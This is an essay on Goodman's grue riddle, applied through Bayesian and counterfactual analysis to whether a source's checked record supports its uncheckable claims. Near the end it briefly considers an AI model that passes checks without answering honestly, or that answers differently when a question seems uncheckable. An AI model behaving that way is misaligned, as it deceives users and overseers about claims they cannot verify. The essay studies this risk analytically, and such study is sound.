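# Goodman's grue problem and the inference from a source's checked record to its unchecked claims

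## What is the grue problem, and how does a source's record raise it?

The new riddle of induction is a problem in the philosophy of science. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised it in a short note in 1946 and set it out at length in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). It concerns enumerative induction, which reasons from examined cases to unexamined ones. For example, every piece of copper tested so far conducts electricity, so the next piece will too. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies this reasoning, since no rule of logic leads from past cases to future ones. Any set of observations fits many patterns, and patterns that agree about everything observed so far can disagree about everything else. Goodman asked which of these patterns a reasonable person may extend to new cases, a question that remains even if Hume's is set aside.

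The same question arises about trust. People often trust a witness, a reference work, an instrument or an AI system on things nobody can check because it has been right whenever anyone could check it. But that record fits both the belief that the source is accurate in general and the belief that it is accurate only where people can check. Goodman's riddle about emeralds is the clearest model of this problem.

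### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

Every emerald examined so far has been green. We can define a new word, *grue*, for things that are either examined before some future time t, say 1 January 2030, and green, or not examined before t and blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue, so the evidence for "all emeralds are green" is also evidence for "all emeralds are grue". The two generalisations differ only about emeralds not examined before t, which are green if the first is true and blue if the second is.

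All emeralds can be grue in Goodman's sense without any emerald changing colour. The blue ones would already be in the ground, and they would happen to be the ones that nobody will dig up before 2030. Later writers often simplify the definition. Sober, in *No Model, No Inference*, drops the clause about examination and defines grue by time alone, and *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) uses emeralds that are green until the start of 2030 and blue afterwards. The simplification is harmless for most purposes, but Goodman's wording is better for judging sources because it separates what people have examined from what they have not.

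Nobody expects blue emeralds, but it is hard to say why not. In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) contrasts Goodman with Hume, explaining that Goodman accepts that nothing justifies the belief that an inductive conclusion is likely to be true, and asks why people treat some statements as legitimate conjectures but dismiss others that the data support equally well. Scorzato proposes a solution, but reports that in seventy years none has won wide acceptance and that many philosophers have given up hope of one.

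Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if people may properly extend it from observed cases to unobserved ones. Green is projectible, but grue is not. The problem also arises with ordinary predicates, though the oddness of "grue" makes it harder to ignore. In Goodman's examples, the fact that one piece of copper conducts electricity is a reason to think that other pieces do, but the fact that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to think that the other men there are third sons.

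### Grue and bleen as the basic words

The natural complaint is that grue is a cheat. Its definition contains a date and two colours stitched together, while green is just green.

Goodman answered with a companion word. A thing is *bleen* if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with grue and bleen as their basic colour words would have to define "green" in those terms. They would say that a thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. In their language, "green" is the predicate with a date in it. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* translates the hypothesis that all emeralds are green into the claim that emeralds are grue until 2030 and bleen from then on, which looks much more complicated than "all emeralds are grue". The two vocabularies translate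 into each other perfectly, and the words of either look contrived when defined in the other.

Scorzato takes this trick to its limit by bundling all of a theory's assumptions into one new symbol Ξ, defined so that the theory holds exactly when Ξ = 0. In that notation, any theory, however complicated, has only one hypothesis. Every absurd theory that agrees with the data is therefore short in some language.

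Philosophers have tried to break the tie by finding a difference between the words themselves. Rudolf Carnap, replying to Goodman in 1947, suggested that a purely qualitative property, one that people can express without naming any particular thing or position, is projectible, and that a purely positional one is not. Richard Swinburne looked at how people apply the words. People can tell that a stone is green just by looking, but to tell that it is grue they must also know the date. This asymmetry is real, at least for creatures with human eyesight, and translation does not remove it.

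It is less clear whether this is the right asymmetry, because some legitimate predicates refer to a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives the example of "occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang", which can be useful in cosmology. Autumn leaves are a case closer to Goodman's. *The Problem Of Grue Isn't* (2015) points out that a grue-like word built from green and red, with the right date, is the correct word to project for leaves. The paper concludes that grue never threatened induction, because people reject blue emeralds on the understanding that something causes the green and that this cause will not stop on an arbitrary date.

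This seems right as an account of what people actually do. Sober similarly traces the preference for green to the belief that emeralds share a physical structure that determines their colour. But this account moves the problem rather than solving it, because the belief that the cause will go on working is itself a projection from past cases. Sober accepts this. He holds that the inference depends on background assumptions about the future, which past experience cannot replace.

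### A source with a perfect record

The grue problem can be restated with claims in place of emeralds and truth in place of colour. A source is anything that makes claims, such as a person, an almanac, a pressure gauge or a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that answers questions in prose). A *checkable claim* is one whose truth people can establish without relying on its source.

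Suppose a source has made 100 checkable claims, someone has checked them all, and all are true. Someone then asks it how many birds were in the air over Paris at noon on 1 June 1400, and it replies with a number. The question has a right answer, but no document gives it and nobody will ever work it out.

There are two competing hypotheses about this source. Under *uniform accuracy*, it is accurate on checkable and uncheckable claims alike. Under *restricted accuracy*, it is accurate on claims people can check and arbitrary on the rest, meaning that its answers there have no connection to the facts and are true only by luck.

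| Claims | On uniform accuracy | On restricted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 checked claims | true | true |
| Checkable claims that nobody has checked | true | true |
| Uncheckable claims, such as the birds over Paris | true | true only by luck |

The middle row covers claims that nobody has checked but someone could. An auditor who opens fifty invoices to judge the other five thousand is making an ordinary inference from a sample, and restricted accuracy gives no reason to doubt it, because anyone could open the other invoices too. But checking more claims, however many, only adds to the rows where the two hypotheses agree, since both entail the record. As Sober shows for green and grue, observations that two hypotheses both entail cannot change which is more probable, so any reason to prefer one must come from something other than the record.

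A source's 100 successes count for something, but they may count for very little, as an example adapted from Sober shows. Someone fills an urn with a thousand balls, picked at random from a stock that is half red and half green. Someone else draws balls from the urn without replacement, and every one is green. Each draw makes it more probable that the whole urn is green, since one fewer ball is left that could be red. But the next ball is still as likely to be red as green, because chance alone put each ball there. (Sober's sampler returns each ball before drawing again, which makes green slightly more likely on the next draw, since a ball already seen can come up twice.) Similarly, 100 verified claims raise the probability that a source is right about everything, even if its number for the birds is a pure guess. They are evidence about the birds only if some common process produces both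 the answers people can check and the answers they cannot.

Goodman's invented vocabulary also has a counterpart here. Call a claim *tralse* if it is checkable and true, or uncheckable and false, and *frue* if it is checkable and false, or uncheckable and true. To people who grew up with these words, a source that always tells the truth would seem strange, because it makes tralse claims wherever anyone can check and frue claims everywhere else.

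Swinburne's test is less helpful for these words than it was for colours. A person can see that a stone is green without knowing the date. But finding out that a claim is true, without taking the source's word for it, means checking it, so anyone who does this also knows that the claim is checkable. They can therefore tell, with no further information, that it is tralse.

### Where emeralds and sources differ

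Any particular grue hypothesis can be tested once its date t arrives. If t is the start of 2030, a miner who digs up a green emerald that January refutes it. The riddle survives because another hypothesis with a later date takes its place. Restricted accuracy cannot be tested this way, because any claim that somebody manages to check was checkable after all. If a monk's count of the birds over Paris turned up in an attic next year, the source's answer would move into the middle row of the table, where the hypotheses do not differ. The find would still bear on a related hypothesis, that a source is accurate only where its makers could have *foreseen* a check. Like a grue hypothesis, this one can be refuted, and it may be the more interesting hypothesis in practice.

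Calling a claim arbitrary is also weaker than calling it false. A grue emerald that nobody examines before t must be blue, but a source with restricted accuracy may happen to give the right number for the birds over Paris. The terms "tralse" and "frue" therefore fit only a source that is reliably wrong where its claims can't be checked. If its claims there are arbitrary, no translation can recover the truth from them.

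The weakness makes restricted accuracy easier to believe than its counterpart about emeralds. To answer every yes-or-no question about medieval birds wrongly, a source would need to know as much as one that always answered correctly, but it could give arbitrary answers without knowing anything. Arbitrary answers are also less useful, because people could learn nothing from them, whereas they could get the right answers by reversing those of a source they knew to be reliably wrong.

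The prospect of a check can help make a source accurate, whereas looking at an emerald does nothing to its colour. A contractor who knows which joints the inspector will open up has a reason to do those joints properly, and a student who has worked out what the examiner asks may learn that and little else. Even a source that knows nothing about checks can owe its record to them, because people keep the almanacs that pass and throw the others away. The record therefore fits a further hypothesis just as well, *check-passing*, on which the source says whatever a checker would accept, true or not. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes the corresponding risk for AI systems as learning to "predict what humans would say" instead of answering honestly.

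So restricted accuracy has a mechanism, which the grue hypothesis about emeralds lacks. Hypotheses of this form are common in laboratories. Scorzato's example is the suspicion that a device malfunctioned on a particular day, which scientists have to take seriously even though they can test only a tiny fraction of such suspicions. We can reject the hypothesis that unexamined emeralds are blue because no known cause could make them differ from examined ones, but we can't reject restricted accuracy for that reason until someone has investigated why the source's checked claims were true.

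### Goodman's answer and the history of a word

Goodman thought the solution lay in how predicates have been used, not in their meaning or form. People have projected "green" countless times, from grass they had seen to grass they had not, and have hardly ever projected "grue". Goodman called this accumulated use *entrenchment*. His rule, roughly, is that when two hypotheses fit the same evidence and conflict, the one with the better-entrenched predicate wins. One great merit of the proposal is that it avoids the symmetry argument, because a definition that makes "green" look like the more complicated word does not change how often people have projected either word.

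The usual complaint about entrenchment is that a predicate's history is the wrong sort of thing to appeal to. Sober finds it a mystery why people's use of a predicate should be evidence that any hypothesis is true. Defenders of Goodman sometimes reply that the new riddle asks only for a description of inductive practice, not a justification of it. Sober doubts that the description is correct. He adds that entrenchment cannot help, even in principle, anyone who wants to know what the evidence supports, because how entrenched a word is now is a fact about past events, and the green and grue hypotheses agree about those.

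*Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022), a 1960s article that Cambridge University Press put online that year, also argues that the theory fails to solve the grue problem. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which applies the riddle to machine learning, remarks that entrenchment might reflect an arbitrary accident of history, in that green things strike people as alike because recognising them was useful to their ancestors.

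That last remark suggests a partial defence. If usefulness shaped the vocabulary, then words that led to bad predictions will have tended to drop out, so a word's survival is some evidence in its favour. W. V. Quine suggested something like this about the innate human sense of similarity. Brian Skyrms, whose essay *Bayesian Projectibility* follows Sober's in the same volume, thinks Goodman's approach broadly right, provided that judgments about which predicates to project draw on both earlier judgments and how the earlier projections turned out. He admits that this is circular but does not think the circle vicious. Counting results as well as use at least bases the theory on evidence, but Sober's objection still applies to grue words whose date has yet to arrive, since those have not yet led to a bad prediction.

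The amendment that rescues entrenchment also stops it from favouring accuracy over restricted accuracy for a source's uncheckable claims. People have long projected "accurate" from checkable claims to uncheckable ones, as they have with witnesses, priests and travellers, but nobody has found out whether the projection succeeded for even one uncheckable claim. The many known successes all lie in the first two rows of the table, and each was equally a success for restricted accuracy.

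Even the history of use is short for AI systems, since language models have been in general use for only a few years. People rely every day on answers from them that they never check, but most of those answers are about matters that somebody could check, such as a dosage or a date, so they fall in the middle row. Goodman allowed a new predicate to inherit entrenchment from an older and broader one, so "accurate", said of a language model, might inherit entrenchment from the long use of "accurate" for human informants. This works only if language models are sources of the same kind as people, and someone who takes restricted accuracy seriously has no reason to grant that.

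People who think about this professionally don't treat the projection as settled either. Commenting on another Alignment Forum post, *experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, one person describes the hope that machine learning will handle important decisions nobody can train it on directly, by generalising from feedback on easier ones. The commenter calls this "optimism about generalization" and is sceptical of it. A single forum comment is thin evidence about a field, but people don't ordinarily have this kind of doubt about whether the next emerald will be green. The same commenter mentions a different ground for hope, that there may be few or no decisions on which humans never get the right answer, and that people need not hand those few to machine learning. If so, fewer uncheckable claims matter than one might fear, though the ones that remain are no easier to believe.

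## How much can a record on checkable claims show about uncheckable ones?

A good record on checkable claims makes a source's uncheckable claims more believable, but only up to a limit. The limit depends on how plausible it seemed, before anyone looked at the record, that the source would be accurate only on checkable claims. Further checking cannot raise the limit. This follows from Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence.

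### What the record leaves unchanged

The theorem is easiest to use in terms of odds. For two hypotheses, H1 and H2, and some evidence E:

P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)]

The left side is the *posterior odds*, or how many times more probable H1 is than H2 after the evidence. The first bracket is the *prior odds*, the same ratio before the evidence. The second bracket is the ratio of the two hypotheses' *likelihoods*. A hypothesis's likelihood is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true.

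Suppose someone thinks a coin is four times as likely to be fair as to have two heads, and then sees it land heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin does so half the time, so the odds in favour of a fair coin fall from 4:1 to 2:1. A second head brings them down to 1:1.

Sober applies this to emeralds. The green and grue hypotheses both entail the observations, so both likelihoods are 1. Their ratio is therefore 1, and the observations don't change the odds between the hypotheses.

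The observations still raise the probability of both generalisations, because they rule out rivals such as "half of all emeralds are red". If green starts at 0.4 and grue at 0.1, and the observations eliminate everything else, the two end at 0.8 and 0.2. Sober measures support by subtracting the old probability from the new one, and by that measure green has gained four times as much as grue. That difference is not evidence for green over grue, because green was four times as probable as grue both before and after the observations.

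Real sources make mistakes, so no sensible version of uniform accuracy entails a perfect record. But the argument needs only equal likelihoods. If a source would be right on 99% of checkable claims under both uniform and restricted accuracy, then any particular run of hits and misses is as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. Neither the successes nor the mistakes people catch change the odds between the two.

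### From generalisations to the next claim

Most people who consult a source want to know whether to believe its next answer, and don't need to know whether it is right about everything. Sober treats this as a separate problem because evidence can support a generalisation without supporting a prediction about the next case, as in the example of the urn of red and green balls.

Sober's condition is that the next case must have a positive *covariance* with the past ones. For two events A and B, the covariance is P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B). It is zero when the events are independent, and positive when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Past green emeralds make it more probable that the next one is green if and only if the covariance is positive. The belief that emeralds share a physical structure would make it positive. Sober holds that without some such belief,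 nobody can tell whether the past cases support the prediction.

A positive covariance may also be too small to make a prediction probable. A prediction with a prior probability of 0.01 can become thirty times more probable and still be more likely false than true. Sober calculates how large the covariance must be for the next emerald to be more likely green than not. Any positive covariance is enough if the prior probability is at least one half, and a lower prior requires a correspondingly larger covariance.

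### A worked example

Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions on which a guesser would be right half the time. One question might be whether more than ten thousand birds were in the air over Paris at noon on 1 June 1400. Someone about to check the source's record considers three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Right on checkable claims | Right on uncheckable claims |
|---|---|---|---|
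| Unreliable throughout | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Uniform accuracy | 0.4 | 99% | 99% |
| Restricted accuracy | 0.1 | 99% | 50% |

Before any checks, the probability that an uncheckable answer is right is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.696. The source then gets every check right.

| Correct checks | Unreliable | Uniform accuracy | Restricted accuracy | Next checkable claim right | Uncheckable claim right |
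|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.745 | 0.696 |
| 1 | 0.336 | 0.532 | 0.133 | 0.826 | 0.760 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.709 | 0.177 | 0.934 | 0.847 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.775 | 0.194 | 0.974 | 0.880 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.799 | 0.200 | 0.989 | 0.892 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.990 | 0.892 |

The record does support the uncheckable claims. Each correct answer is 1.98 times as probable from an accurate source as from an unreliable one, so ten in a row multiply the odds against unreliability by more than 900. A wrong answer would divide those odds by 50, cancelling nearly six correct ones. Once unreliability is effectively ruled out, its half of the probability is divided between the two remaining hypotheses in proportion to their prior probabilities.

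The probability that an uncheckable claim is right barely changes after ten checks, because by then almost no possibility remains besides uniform and restricted accuracy. Uniform accuracy is four times as probable as restricted accuracy in every row of the table, so the probability settles at 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.892 and is still 0.892 after a million checks. A source that was right 99% of the time would have made about ten thousand mistakes by then, but those mistakes would not change the figure. If the source had made none, its accuracy on checkable claims would have to be much closer to 100%, and the limit would be about 0.9.

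Sober's covariance appears in the first step. The probability that one checkable claim and one uncheckable claim are both right is 0.567, while the product of their separate probabilities is only 0.519. The difference is positive because the person doesn't know which hypothesis is true and gives some probability to uniform accuracy, the only one of the three that makes both a good record and a right answer about the birds likely. If the person gave uniform accuracy no probability, the difference would be zero, and the probability that the uncheckable answer is right would stay at 0.5 whatever the record.

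The figure of 0.892 averages two possibilities. Out of 100 uncheckable claims from one source, there is an 80% chance that about 99 are right and a 20% chance that about 50 are. The average can mislead someone into expecting about 89 to be right. Because the claims share a source, basing a decision on a hundred of them does not spread the risk.

### How far the ceiling moves

With these accuracy figures, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.49s, where s is the prior probability of uniform accuracy divided by the combined prior probability of uniform and restricted accuracy. In the example, s is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. The ceiling is 0.985 if the prior odds of uniform to restricted accuracy are 99 to 1, 0.941 if they are 9 to 1, 0.745 if they are even, and only slightly better than chance, at 0.549, if they are 1 to 9.

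The prior probability of general unreliability does not appear in the formula. Someone much more suspicious of the source might assign 0.9 to unreliability, 0.08 to uniform accuracy and 0.02 to restricted accuracy. This person starts with a probability of only 0.539 that an uncheckable claim is true, but reaches 0.888 after ten correct checks and 0.892 after twenty, the same value the less suspicious person reached. So checking can settle a disagreement about whether a source is any good, but not one about whether its accuracy extends to claims that can't be checked.

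A good record on checkable claims can even lower the probability of uncheckable ones. Suppose we replace restricted accuracy with the hypothesis that a source is right on 99% of checkable claims and wrong on 99% of the others, and give this hypothesis a probability of 0.4, against 0.1 for uniform accuracy and 0.5 for unreliability. Before any checks, an uncheckable claim has a probability of 0.353 of being right. A long run of successes lowers this to 0.206, because it effectively rules out unreliability, under which the claim would have had an even chance of being right. This pattern of accuracy is far-fetched for most sources, but less so for an informant planted to build up trust before telling an important lie.

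The priors therefore matter a great deal, and Sober distrusts them. If they are supposed to be objective, he sees no way to assign them unless a chance process produced the thing in question, and no such process produced the laws of nature. If they only express how confident someone feels, he doesn't see why they should count as reasons. The 0.4 in the example is no better justified.

Sources are a slightly easier case than laws of nature because there are many of them to count. Anyone who has checked a few hundred almanacs can estimate how often an almanac is unreliable, so the 0.5 could come from experience. But the 4-to-1 split of the remainder could not, because estimating it would require checking whether almanacs with good records are also right about claims that nobody can check.

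Setting either prior to zero doesn't avoid the difficulty. *Grades of Inductive Skepticism* (Skyrms, 2014) describes a dogmatist who is certain that a coin favours heads. If its true chance of heads is a quarter, no number of tosses will teach him this, although he is sure that he will learn the truth. Someone who rules out restricted accuracy from the start is in the same position if the source has it, and will grow more confident in the source's uncheckable claims with every check.

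### Exchangeability and what counts as the same experiment

The calculation treats checkable and uncheckable claims as two kinds of case, while people who project a source's record without thinking about it treat them as one. Probability theory describes this difference precisely using the idea of exchangeability. A person's probabilities for a series of cases are *exchangeable* if reordering the cases doesn't change them, so that only the number of successes matters.

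Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, illustrates this with two emeralds, each green or blue. Exchangeability requires that green-then-blue be as probable as blue-then-green, but this alone doesn't guarantee learning. Someone who gives each of the four possible sequences a probability of one quarter has exchangeable beliefs, but treats the emeralds like tosses of a fair coin. Reasoning this way, they could see 99 green emeralds without becoming more confident that the hundredth will be green. Someone who instead gives one third each to "both green", "both blue" and "one of each" will raise the probability that the other emerald is green from a half to two thirds after seeing one green emerald.

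The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that if a person's probabilities for an endless series of yes-or-no cases are exchangeable, they match those of someone who thinks every case has the same unknown chance of success and learns about that chance from the cases. Observed frequencies will then shape what the person expects next, unless they were already certain of the chance or had ruled out the relevant values.

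If every possible chance of success seems equally likely at first, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule gives the probability of another success after p successes and q failures as (p + 1) / (p + q + 2). Schwarz, in *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, uses the example of 100 black ravens, after which the next is black with a probability of about 0.99. If all of a source's claims were exchangeable in this way, 100 correct checks would give its answer about the birds over Paris the same probability, 101/102, and enough further correct checks would bring it as close to 1 as we like.

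Skyrms's account of projectibility builds on de Finetti's theorem. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his essays, *From Zeno to Arbitrage*, exchangeability is one of many symmetries that a person's beliefs may have, and each symmetry comes with a class of regularities that the person will project. On this view, whether a predicate is projectible depends on how a person's beliefs are organised, not on its meaning alone. Skyrms describes this in terms of repeated experiments, where someone whose beliefs don't change from one repetition to the next will expect stable frequencies. But they must first decide what counts as repeating the same experiment, and two people may decide differently.

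The three hypotheses of the worked example differ on whether asking a source about the birds over Paris repeats the experiment of asking it about something people can look up. Given one checkable claim and one uncheckable claim, the source could be right about only the checkable one or only the uncheckable one. Under uniform accuracy, each outcome has a probability of 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099, and under general unreliability each has a probability of 0.25, so swapping the claims makes no difference under either hypothesis. Under restricted accuracy, the first outcome has a probability of 0.495 and the second 0.005, so swapping the claims changes the probability by a factor of 99.

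A person who considers only uniform accuracy and general unreliability will treat checkable and uncheckable claims as interchangeable, because mixing exchangeable hypotheses always gives exchangeable beliefs. Giving restricted accuracy a probability of 0.1 breaks this symmetry. It also accounts for the whole gap in the table between the next checkable claim, whose probability reaches 0.99, and the uncheckable one, whose probability stops at 0.892.

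Restricted accuracy still leaves claims interchangeable within each kind, checkable or uncheckable. Schwarz describes this weaker condition, *partial exchangeability*, as requiring only some reorderings to leave the probabilities unchanged. Someone whose beliefs have this form acts as though the source had two unknown chances of being right, one for each kind of claim. By checking claims, they learn about the first chance, but they learn about the second only to the extent that they already believed the two were related.

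The reassuring part of de Finetti's and Skyrms's results does not help with uncheckable claims. They show that people who start with different open-minded priors will come to agree given enough experience, but that experience has to include the cases in question. Nobody ever observes whether an uncheckable claim was right, so experience never changes what someone initially believed about how a source's chance of being right on checkable claims relates to its chance on uncheckable ones.

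Treating everything as exchangeable also has a drawback, even for claims people can check. Neth gives the example of emeralds that alternate between green and blue. However long the alternation lasts, a person with exchangeable beliefs will keep giving the next emerald about a one-half chance of being green, because their prediction depends on how many of each color they have seen and not on the order. Similarly, a person who treated all of a source's claims as exchangeable could watch it get every date right and every sum wrong, and would never learn to trust its dates more than its sums. In practice, people sort a source's claims by subject and difficulty as soon as they have a reason to, so it's reasonable to wonder whether checkability is another difference that matters.

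### Whether anything favours one symmetry over another

Beliefs can be exchangeable over strange predicates as well as ordinary ones. Schwarz makes up the words "blight", for ravens that are black if they are among the first hundred and white if they come later, and "whack", for the reverse. A person whose beliefs are exchangeable over blight and whack will expect a white raven after seeing a hundred black ones. "Tralse" and "frue" work the same way for claims. If beliefs about a source are exchangeable over those words and every chance of tralse seems equally likely at first, then after 100 of its claims have been checked and found true, the probability that its answer about the birds is *false* is 101/102.

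Skyrms accepts that this person violates no law of probability and, according to Neth, holds that there is no objective way to choose between the symmetries. Schwarz thinks this abandons the problem and amounts to scepticism about induction. In his view, evidence can make it irrational to be confident that the sun will not rise tomorrow, even for someone whose beliefs are perfectly consistent. The two seem to disagree mainly about whether a solution need only show what consistent people are already committed to, as Skyrms wants, or must give a reason that also holds for people who start from different assumptions.

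Neth's *Random Emeralds* gives such a reason for emeralds. If people sample emeralds at random, and a stone's colour is independent of when they examine it, their beliefs about green must be exchangeable, which limits the probability of grue. Suppose people will examine ten emeralds, and the grue hypothesis is that the first five are green and the rest blue. Exchangeability makes all 252 arrangements of five green and five blue stones equally probable, so the grue hypothesis cannot start with a probability above 1/252. If there are fifty emeralds and the hypothesis is still that only the first five are green, the limit is 1/2,118,760. No such limit applies to "all emeralds are green", and the argument doesn't depend on which words a language treats as basic.

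If the claims people can check were a random sample of all the claims a source makes, the argument would set a similar limit on the hypothesis that the source is right about those claims and wrong about the rest. They aren't a random sample, because a claim is usually checkable when somebody left a document or can take a measurement, and the source may have used the same document. Neth says that his conditions don't always hold, and gives the example of a shady broker who chooses which emeralds to show and also sells bets on the next one.

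### The model a source would need

Sober sums up his analysis in a slogan for scientists, "no model, no inference". The model is the set of background assumptions that connect the data to the hypotheses, and he adds that calling the green hypothesis simpler does not supply those assumptions. For emeralds, the model is so familiar that people forget they are using it. For a source, the model has to describe how the source arrives at its answers and whether that method would also work on claims nobody can check.

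A formula calculates the heights in a harbour's tide table from the positions of the moon and the sun. Anyone who knows this has good reason to trust the height it gives for an unrecorded tide in 1750, provided the harbour has kept its shape, because the same formula produced the entries people have checked and a tide's height doesn't depend on whether anyone measured it. They might reasonably think the table is 999 times as likely to be accurate throughout as to be accurate only for the checked tides. In that case, the checked record can raise the probability that the table is accurate throughout to at most 0.999.

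Suppose a medium has told a hundred clients their grandmothers' maiden names and got every one right. Her record is as good as the tide table's. But parish registers contain maiden names, and if she looked them up, her success is no evidence that the messages she passes on from the grandmothers are genuine. A client who learns about the registers should move the prior odds a long way towards restricted accuracy, and another hundred correct names would not move them back.

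In both cases, the useful information is about how the source works and comes from outside the record. An engineer can read the tide formula, and a sceptical client can find out who has been visiting the parish office. People who know nothing of this kind about a source can still assign probabilities to the two hypotheses, but the ceiling will then reflect only their assumptions.

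## Would the checked claims have been accurate if nobody could check them?

The formula behind the tide table would have given the same heights even if nobody had ever measured a tide, whereas the medium would have had no names to give without the parish registers.

Several philosophers have treated emeralds in the same way. On their view, grue is a bad word to project because whether a stone is grue, unlike whether it is green, depends on whether anyone has examined it. They propose an *independence condition*, which says that the property should not depend on how people drew or observed the sample. Statisticians already worry about this kind of dependence when they look out for biased samples. These philosophers need no list of respectable predicates, since any predicate may be projectible in the right circumstances.

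### Cooked lobsters

T. E. Wilkerson made the suggestion in a two-page note in 1973. He thought the date in Goodman's definition served only to separate the emeralds in the sample from the rest. A grue emerald is then one that is green and in the sample, or blue and outside it. If all emeralds are in fact green, an emerald is grue exactly when it is in the sample, and nobody would conclude that all emeralds are in the sample just because the sampled ones are.

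Wilkerson didn't explain what this dependence is, and it can be indirect. Someone who has seen lobsters only at dinner has seen only red ones, but shouldn't conclude that all lobsters are red. Live ones are greenish black, and, as Physics Today's *Why Do Lobsters Change Color When Cooked?* (2002) explains, boiling makes the proteins in the shell release their pigment, which turns red. The inference fails because the diner's lobsters were boiled and the ones in the sea were not, rather than because the word "red" is odd.

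Frank Jackson proposed a test in 1975 that covers both cases. As the Oxford Philosophical Society states it, an argument from examined cases needs an extra, counterfactual premise, that those cases would still have had the property if nobody had examined them. *Gruesome Counterfactuals* (Warren, 2021) explains how this separates green from grue. An examined green emerald would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but it would not have been grue, since an unexamined stone has to be blue to be grue. Jackson applied the test to any feature that the examined cases share. The diner's lobsters had all been cooked, and they would not have been red otherwise.

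In 1980, Jackson and Robert Pargetter changed Jackson's test to require that the examined things would also still have belonged to the group if nobody had examined them. The original test goes wrong with *emerose*, another word Goodman invented, which applies to anything that is either an examined emerald or an unexamined rose. Every examined emerose is green and would have been green unexamined, so the original test permits the conclusion that all emeroses are green, which implies that unexamined roses are green. The new requirement rules this out because an emerald that nobody examines isn't an emerose.

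The 1980 version also changed the default, which matters more for sources. In Jackson's first version, *knowing* that the property depends on a shared feature blocks the inference, so the inference goes ahead by default. R. M. Sainsbury's version, as the University of Notre Dame presents it, has the same default, since instances confirm a generalisation unless there is good reason to believe in such a feature. The 1980 version requires a reasonable belief that the property is *independent*. This makes little difference for emeralds, because almost everyone knows enough about them. But many people consult sources without any idea how those sources work, and Jackson's first version lets them project a good record while the 1980 version does not. Neither default seems right for everyone. Someone with no evidence of dependence still has to give restricted accuracy some probability, and that probability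 limits how much the record can show.

Peter Godfrey-Smith made the condition depend on the facts, not on what anyone believes. On his version, an inference fails if there is a *confounder*, a feature that the examined cases share, that some other members of the group lack, and that explains why the examined cases have the property. This rules out the bad inferences about lobsters and grue, but it also rules out good ones. Most crows are black because they are rich in melanin, and albino crows are not, so melanin is a confounder. A naturalist who had seen thousands of black crows and inferred that all crows are black would therefore have reasoned badly. That is too harsh, because careful reasoning can lead to a false conclusion. Likewise, a reader who trusts a carefully edited encyclopedia has not reasoned badly if the editors happened to miss an error in the entry she read.

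Warren distinguishes *justification*, which depends on what a person believes, from *entitlement*, which can depend on facts the person doesn't know. A reader whose almanac is sound throughout may be entitled to trust it, but that entitlement gives the reader no way to find out whether the almanac is sound.

### Three ways to take away the check

When we apply these tests to a source, the property in question is the accuracy of its answers, meaning whether what it says matches how things were. Accuracy can depend on whether anyone can check, even when the facts don't. The number of birds over Paris in 1400 is the same whether or not anyone can look it up, but the prospect of a check can change the source's answer.

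Suppose a bookkeeper prepares accounts for sixty branches of a firm and knows which forty the auditors check. His accounts for those forty, which include Leeds, have always been accurate. One year the auditors run out of time and skip Leeds. The Leeds accounts are accurate anyway, because he expected an audit. The next year, a fire in Leeds destroys the duplicate receipts, the auditors' only means of checking his figures, and he doesn't hear about it. Nobody can check that year's Leeds accounts, but they are still accurate. If he had heard about the fire before he started, they might not have been.

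An accurate checked claim raises three counterfactual questions. Would the source still have been right if nobody had happened to check (*no check*), if nobody could have checked (*no possible check*), or if the source had believed that nobody could check (*no expected check*)? The bookkeeper would still have been right under *no check* and *no possible check*, yet his record is no guide to the twenty branches the auditors never look at.

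| Source | No check | No possible check | No expected check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | Still right | Still right, within its working range | Does not arise |
| Eyewitness | Still right | Depends on whether her account drew on the evidence that confirms it | Depends on her honesty |
| Bookkeeper who knows the audit list | Still right | Still right, if he doesn't know | Perhaps wrong |
| AI system trained on graded answers | Still right | Depends on what grading contributed | Depends on whether it answers differently when a question looks uncheckable |

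A thermometer's reading doesn't depend on whether there is a second thermometer in the room. But places where nobody can take a second reading are often unusual in other ways. Mercury freezes at about −39°C, so a mercury thermometer that has been accurate in every kitchen will fail on a cold enough night at an unmanned polar hut, and it would fail there even if someone were checking it. A source can therefore be less accurate on uncheckable claims even if checking has no influence on it.

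The eyewitness is a harder case. Suppose security footage confirms her description of a car. If she remembers the car from the street, she would have described it just as well if the camera had been broken. If she saw the footage on the news before making her statement, she would have been less accurate without it. She may be honest and still unable to tell which parts of her memory came from the footage. Dishonesty matters only for *no expected check*, where a witness with something to hide might invent more about events that no camera covered.

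Suppose the AI system is a language model whose makers have people or programs grade its answers, then adjust it to make answers like the highly graded ones more likely. After training, a user can look up an answer only once the model has produced it, so the lookup can't affect the answer's accuracy and *no check* easily holds. *No possible check* depends on how the model was trained. If nobody had been able to grade answers to a certain kind of question, training would have produced a somewhat different model, and the actual model's accuracy on those questions might depend heavily on the grading. *No expected check* depends on whether the model's answers would be less accurate if a question had features typical of questions nobody can check. We can ask this without deciding whether a language model has beliefs, and the answer depends partly on what training rewards.

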